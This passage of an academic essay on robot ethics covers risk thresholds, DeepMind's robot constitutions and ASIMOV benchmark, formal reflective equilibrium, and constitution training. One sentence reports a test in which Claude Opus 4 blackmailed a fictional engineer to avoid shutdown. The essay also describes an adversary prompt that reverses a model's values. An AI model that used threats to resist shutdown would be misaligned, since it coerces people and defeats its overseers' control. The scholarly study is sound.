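| Worth 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Worth 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keeping a promise | 0.5 | 0 |

Painting dominates in the table, which assumes a 0.5 chance that there was a promise. If that chance is 0.49, the game has a 0.51 chance of a result worth at least 20 and painting has a 0.49 chance, so neither option dominates. The 0.5 limit is therefore not arbitrary, but it is far too high for serious harms. Tarsney agrees that a judge should not accept a 0.49 chance that the defendant is innocent, and presents the result as a minimum requirement that other principles may make stricter.

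The moderate view can answer the charge of arbitrariness more easily. On this view, the weight of a risk rises steadily with its probability, and the verdict changes where the reasons on each side balance, as in any decision. Only the exact value of W remains arbitrary. The hospital committee's judgments required a threshold between 20 and 70 points, but nothing the committee believed favoured 41 over 40. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and drivers do not usually conclude that a town should have none. Absolutists face the same charge, because an absolute constraint also needs a limit on risk.

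### What a designer would have to specify

A hospital that adopted the moderate view would have to give its robot at least these settings:

| Setting | Possible choice |
|---|---|
| Weight of each infringement | 40 points for a shove that bruises someone, more for a broken bone |
| Effect of probability | Proportional, so a 0.1 chance of a shove weighs 4 points |
| Unit | Each trip, with a yearly review of the fleet and of risks to regular staff |
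| Benefits that count | Lower risk of death or injury, but not time saved |
| If every plan infringes a right | Take the plan with the best balance, then report it |

The second setting is open to dispute. In *Risky Killing*, Lazar (2017) argues that killing an innocent person is worse when the risk of doing so was higher, because it shows more disrespect for the victim and does more to undermine his security. If so, W should rise with p. If W doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 as the risk rose from 0.01 to 0.5, the weight would grow from 10 to 1,000, whereas with W fixed at 1,000 it would grow only to 500.

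In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) proposes rethinking what a risk is rather than changing the theory of rights. If normalcy matters as well as probability, a designer might treat a collision that could happen on any busy morning differently from an equally improbable collision that would require several freak failures.

Whichever settings the hospital chooses, the robot needs accurate estimates of small risks, which are hard to check. To be 95% confident that the risk of injury is below one in a million per trip, the hospital would need about three million trips without an injury. One robot making 100 trips a day would take 82 years, while a fleet of a thousand would take a month.

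## Robot constitutions revised case by case

The settings in the hospital's table are mostly numbers and short conditions. Some robots now get their high-level commands from language models, or from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Designers can give these robots moral rules in ordinary English. Researchers call a list of such rules a constitution. To use one, the designer just puts it before every request to the model.

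*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses constitutions to check a robot's instructions. A model receives the constitution, a camera image, a description of the situation and an instruction. It answers whether the instruction violates the constitution, gives a reason, cites a rule and suggests a correction. When someone told a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the model cited a rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

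Like Arkin's governor, this check can veto one proposed action at a time. But the governor applies logical statements to recorded facts, whereas the model must interpret an English sentence each time. In a live demonstration, it allowed someone to cut a banana but rejected cutting a hand, citing a rule against harming living things. On another occasion, it rejected cutting a banana and an egg, calling the banana fragile and the egg alive. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana verdict a failure of common sense, but not the egg verdict, because people disagree about using animals for food.

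They recommend running the check on a separate, protected system, so that someone who tricks the main model cannot also disable its rules. In a small test, they tried a second check on seven dangerous commands to a self-driving car, such as driving into a pedestrian. With no constitution and a plain question, the checking model got five right. Some constitutions raised this to seven, but so did a prompt with no constitution that asked the model to reason step by step and warned it against tricks.

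### Turning scenes and injuries into rules

Asimov wrote his three laws from the top down, as general principles meant to cover everything, whereas Sermanet and colleagues work from the bottom up, starting with an image from videos of robots and people doing everyday tasks. A vision-language model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and an image generator adds it. The vision-language model then generates several situations for the new image and writes instructions for each, some harmless and some undesirable, along with rules that would prevent the undesirable ones.

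An image of a chainsaw on a table, for example, led to a rule never to point a running chainsaw at a living being. The invented situations matter because picking up the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler.

A second set of cases comes from injury reports by about 100 American hospitals. The model wrote scenarios from the 338,265 reports for 2023, such as one in which a man slicing carrots might forget to use the slicer's guard. It made the questions harder by adding facts that should reverse the right answer. A third set consists of dilemmas, some from science fiction.

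The result is the ASIMOV benchmark. The table shows the part used for evaluation, with the totals including training data in the last row.

| Cases | Situations or images | Instructions or answers | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated scenes | 50 | 1,311 | 789 |
| Scenes collected by hand | 59 | 159 | 0 |
| Injuries | 50 | 319 | 163 |
| Dilemmas from amending rules | 100 | 200 | 35 |
| Dilemmas from science fiction | 51 | 284 | 153 |
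| All evaluation cases | 310 | 2,273 | 1,140 |
| With training data | 513,679 | 2,942,060 | 1,140 |

People labelled only about one in 2,600 of the instructions and answers. Their labels record whether an action is undesirable, but not why.

The researchers can build a constitution by picking rules at random or by having a language model summarise them. One summary condensed 765 rules into 306 lines arranged by theme. The best results came from a merging program that goes through the rules one at a time and adds a rule only if it covers something new and raises no ethical problem.

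### Amending a rule with counterexamples

In the amending process, a language model invents a situation that a rule handles badly, writes an amendment to deal with it, and repeats both steps until it finds no more counterexamples or reaches a set number of rounds. For instance, a robot surgeon that strictly obeyed Asimov's First Law might refuse to perform a life-saving operation because cutting the patient would injure her. The amended law therefore requires the robot to minimise harm.

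This amendment fixes the surgery case, but it also turns the First Law from a ban on injuring people into a requirement to minimise harm. A robot following it may injure one person to spare two others, which the original law seemed to forbid. An exception for patients who consent to treatment would also have fixed the surgery case, while keeping everyone else's protection in place. The counterexample shows that the rule needs changing, but both amendments resolve it, and the revision process has no step that compares them.

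The model generates both the cases and the responses to them. The researchers use the human labels only after the revisions, to score the result.

### How closely the constitutions match people's answers

Sermanet and colleagues scored 339 constitutions in two conditions, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. In normal mode, the model applies the constitution. In adversary mode, a prompt tells it that its sense of good and bad is reversed but that it must still follow the constitution. The reversal is meant to show how much guidance comes from the rules themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers that match the human labels.

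| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Three laws, ten rounds of amendments | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| 32 rules from scenes | 2,990 | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| The same 32 rules, five rounds | 33,776 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
| 32 rules from science fiction, two rounds | 12,545 | 85.8 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
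| 128 rules from scenes, ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The best average, 84.3%, and the rise from 68.7% to 80.6% after amendment both depend heavily on adversary mode. In normal mode, the best constitution in the table beats having no constitution by only 4.1 points. The model did worse with the original 32 rules than with no constitution, and 3.1 points better than with no constitution after the researchers amended the rules. These comparisons are inexact because a model without a constitution answers a vaguer question, whether the instruction is undesirable.

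The top score is probably also slightly too high, since the researchers picked it from 339 results on the same labels. With 1,140 labels, chance alone could move a score by about two points either way. Google has since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a newer model might gain more or less from the same rules.

Longer constitutions generally did better, mostly because they held up in adversary mode. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules rely less on the model's own values. A model can follow a rule against leaving a fenced area even if it has swapped good and bad. This may also explain why amending the three laws lowered agreement by 11.1 points in adversary mode but only 3.6 in normal mode, since an instruction to minimise harm depends on the model's view of what is harmful.

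The best constitution is about as long as a short novel. This undermines one of the main reasons for writing rules in English, which is that people can read, correct and agree on them before a robot uses them. The amended science-fiction rules are 24 times shorter and score only two points lower. On the injury cases in normal mode, a six-rule constitution did best of those reported, raising Gemini's agreement from 89.7% to 94.7%. The difference is only about eight answers out of 163, but it suggests that a robot with a reliable model may not need a long constitution.

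### Rules from science fiction

The science-fiction rules come from *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), which used a language model to recall moments in 824 films, series, novels and scientific books when a robot or AI made an important decision. For each moment, the model described the situation, the machine's choice and some better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers, and people labelled 264 of the answers. The model agreed with the labels 79.4% of the time with no constitution and 95.8% of the time with one generated from the stories. With the generated constitution, agreement was 92.3% in adversary mode.

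The fictional machines' decisions matched the labels only 21.2% of the time. We can learn little about real AI from this comparison, because a story about a machine that always behaves well would be dull. The model's high score is also less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark left out cases where people didn't reach a consensus, the cases where a robot would most need guidance.

The stories add conflicts between a machine's orders and people's interests, which are rarer in pictures of kitchens. They can also produce odd rules, such as one from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* that forbids a robot to start violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". This rule would let the robot hurt someone to protect itself, whereas Asimov put a robot's survival below human safety. The merging program rejected 579 rules for ethical problems while it assembled one constitution of 128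 rules.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

In reflective equilibrium, a counterexample may lead someone to change either the rule or the verdict. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned this idea into a program, which makes it easier to see how much of the method the amending process captures. In their model, a person has a set of commitments, which are the claims he or she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures:

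- Account is high when the theory implies the person's commitments and nothing else.
- Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot.
- Faithfulness is high when the person keeps the commitments he or she started with.

Each measure equals 1 − x², where x measures how far the combination falls short. The total score Z is a weighted average, and in the published examples it is

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

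The program first picks the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then picks the commitments that score best with that theory. It repeats these steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change.

One of the published examples has seven abstract sentences. They could stand for two rules for a care robot and five verdicts about what it should do:

| Verdict | "Obey the patient" | "Protect her health" |
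|---|---|---|
| Change the TV channel when she asks | Yes | No answer |
| Bring her a cigarette when she asks | Yes | No |
| Bring her water when she asks | Yes | Yes |
| Call a nurse if she refuses insulin, even if she objects | No | Yes |
| Call for help if she faints | No answer | Yes |

Suppose a designer starts out accepting all five verdicts and neither rule. The rules conflict, so a consistent theory can contain only one of them. The program takes four steps:

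| Step | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt two principles: protect her health, and change the channel when asked | 0.948 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.970 |
| Accept what they imply, including no cigarette | 1 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.987 |
| Drop the principle about the channel | 0.980 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.991 |
| Drop the verdict about the channel | 1 | 1 | 0.918 | 0.992 |

In the first step, the theory contradicts the verdict about the cigarette, which adds a penalty of 1. It also implies two claims the designer has not accepted yet, that the robot should protect her health and that it should not always obey her, and each adds 0.3. Dividing the total of 1.6 by the seven sentences gives x = 0.229, so account is 1 − 0.229² = 0.948.

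By the end, the designer has reversed the verdict about the cigarette and given up a principle. Because the example is symmetrical, the program could equally well have started with "Obey the patient" and reached a result with the same score. The designer would then have decided that the robot should bring the cigarette and should not call the nurse, and would have had no view on whether it should call for help if the patient faints.

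Because the program treats all commitments as equally firm, it gives up the verdict about fainting to make the theory tidier, which hardly anyone would do. Beisbart and colleagues suggest weighting commitments by how strongly people hold them. The list of possible principles is also fixed from the start, so the program cannot invent a rule that a person might propose, such as that the robot should obey the patient only while she is competent and nobody else is harmed. The DeepMind process has the advantage that it can invent new rules.

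The program reached the highest possible score in 95% of 500 runs from random starting points. In three quarters of those cases, the theory implied exactly the person's commitments. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) continues this kind of numerical testing.

### Is amending a constitution reflective equilibrium?

By this standard, the DeepMind process is incomplete, because it revises rules in response to cases but, like the Andersons' program for care robots, never revises a human verdict in response to a rule. It also doesn't measure how systematic the rules are, which helps explain why their number grew elevenfold from 32 in five rounds.

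The labels may not count as "considered judgments" either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judgments in reflective equilibrium are views that the person deliberating actually holds. In the amending process, a language model decides how each counterexample should be judged, and the people who supplied the labels never see the rules.

In normal mode, the best constitution disagrees with the labels about 12% of the time, or in roughly 140 cases. The researchers could add the missing half with fairly little work by showing people each of these cases with the rule behind the constitution's answer, and asking whether they would change the label or the rule. The responses would be more useful than another percentage point of agreement, because they would show which rules people accept on reflection.

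*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) argues that the way companies train language models already resembles wide reflective equilibrium. Developers start with contradictory human judgments, filter out the unreliable ones, state general principles, test the model on difficult cases and revise it. Brophy thinks this describes the process better than the idea of programming a model with a few self-evident axioms. He also thinks a sound process could justify a model's values in a way that good behaviour in ordinary tests cannot. As an example of what such tests can miss, he cites an exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down.

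Brophy admits that current methods often lack two-way revision. In the constitutional training he describes, people write the principles and the model's answers change to fit them. He compares this to a court that can reinterpret a constitution but cannot amend it. In DeepMind's process, by contrast, the rules change while the labels stay fixed.

A wide equilibrium also needs background theories with independent support. In the DeepMind work, Gemini wrote most of the cases, the rules and the amendments, and then judged whether instructions broke the rules. If it tended to overlook people who use wheelchairs, for example, that could affect every stage. Sermanet and colleagues suggest also drawing rules from industrial safety standards, which would provide some independent support.

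Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, cite Brophy and find the comparison between mathematical optimisation and reflective equilibrium useful, but caution that optimisation does not fully amount to reflective equilibrium. Optimisation looks for the best solution to an objective that somebody has already specified, while reflective equilibrium requires people to revise the principles and judgments themselves.

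That seems right about ordinary training, but a program can maximise a specified objective and still revise both principles and verdicts, as Beisbart and colleagues' program does. The caution applies better to the weights in that objective. A designer who saw the program give up the verdict about fainting would conclude that something was wrong with the scoring and change it. The program cannot do this, so a person still has to judge whether the equilibrium is good.

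Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, are more optimistic about automating the process. Their algorithm picks a question, has a language model answer it again in light of all its other current answers, and repeats this until the answers fit together well, so the verdicts themselves change. They prove that, under certain assumptions, favouring coherent answers gives the best guaranteed accuracy among a family of related methods, and present this as support for reflective equilibrium.

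Their guarantee is strongest when the model's starting assumptions are close to the source of the correct answers. It is unclear what that source would be for moral questions. If it is what people usually write, a prejudice found throughout the training text could make the answers more coherent and so survive the process. The algorithm also does not state the principles behind its answers, so people would have less to argue with than in a written constitution.

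People who each reach an equilibrium might still disagree on a constitution. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated communities in which every member was guaranteed to reach their own equilibrium. The communities still struggled to converge on a small number of shared equilibria. Sermanet and colleagues do not propose a universal constitution, because laws and customs differ.

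### Rights or undesirable outcomes?

Some of the generated rules look like rights, in that they give people some control over what the robot may do to them. One constitution requires the robot to respect other people's privacy and property and to obtain consent before it acts. A science-fiction constitution requires it to seek and respect people's explicit choices rather than assume their consent. Other rules describe dangerous behaviour, such as swinging an arm at high speed near a person or dropping things from a height.

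Even the rule about consent leaves out whose consent the robot needs. In the hospital corridor, the doctor who sent the robot might consent to it pushing the bystander, but only the bystander can waive his claim not to be pushed. A rule that treated this claim as a right would forbid the robot to push a person without that person's consent, except in the emergencies listed.

The labels can show whether a constitution captures this difference only if the test cases include it. For example, it is fine for a robot to throw away a patient's old letters if she asked it to, but wrong if the request came from a nurse who wanted a tidy room, although the letters are gone either way. A benchmark could include many pairs like this, in which the physical outcome stays the same and only the consent changes. The technique that made the injury questions harder could generate them, because it already looks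 for a fact that reverses the answer. A constitution that only described bad outcomes would tend to get one case in each pair wrong.

Rights also need some protection from competing rules. The constitution with the consent rule begins with an instruction to always prioritise human safety and well-being. If a competent patient refuses insulin, the two rules conflict, and the model has to decide which matters more. Sermanet and colleagues leave detecting and resolving such conflicts to future work. They also warn that a constitution based on maximising the benefit to humanity could match the labels well and still harm individuals, so designers should not choose a constitution by its score alone.

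### Training models on different moral theories

A designer might hope to protect rights more reliably by training the model on a constitution that puts them first. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether the moral theory in a constitution matters. They trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, only to be helpful, which left it willing to assist with almost anything. They then wrote four constitutions. The deontological one treated people as inviolable and forbade using them merely as means. The others were based on consequentialism, on virtue ethics, and on the idea that an AI should serve humans and defer to them.

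A larger model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests. For each constitution, the researchers trained a copy of the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. They also trained narrower versions using only one type of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts.

All the constitutions made the model much safer, even on kinds of request missing from its training. Even the weakest of the narrower versions reduced harmful answers by about 56 percentage points. With the broader training, the virtue model was the safest, the deontological and consequentialist models were about equal, and the subordinate model was the least safe. The order changed with narrower training, and the consequentialist model was the safest after training on only harassment requests.

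The researchers also asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements typical of different moral outlooks. Models trained on the deontological constitution became more likely to endorse following moral rules whatever the consequences, and those trained on the consequentialist one became less likely to, even though the training examples were refusals of harmful requests rather than moral philosophy. The effect was weaker for the subordinate model, partly because its answers were so hedged.

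The theory in a constitution can therefore influence a model's stated beliefs, but this does not yet show that a robot would respect anyone's rights. The safety tests used requests that any reasonable moral theory would rule out, such as help with making weapons. The corridor case is harder because respecting the bystander's claim can leave a patient worse off. A model whose questionnaire answers support inviolable rights might still order the shove when the patient's heart has stopped, and the experiment included no such choices.
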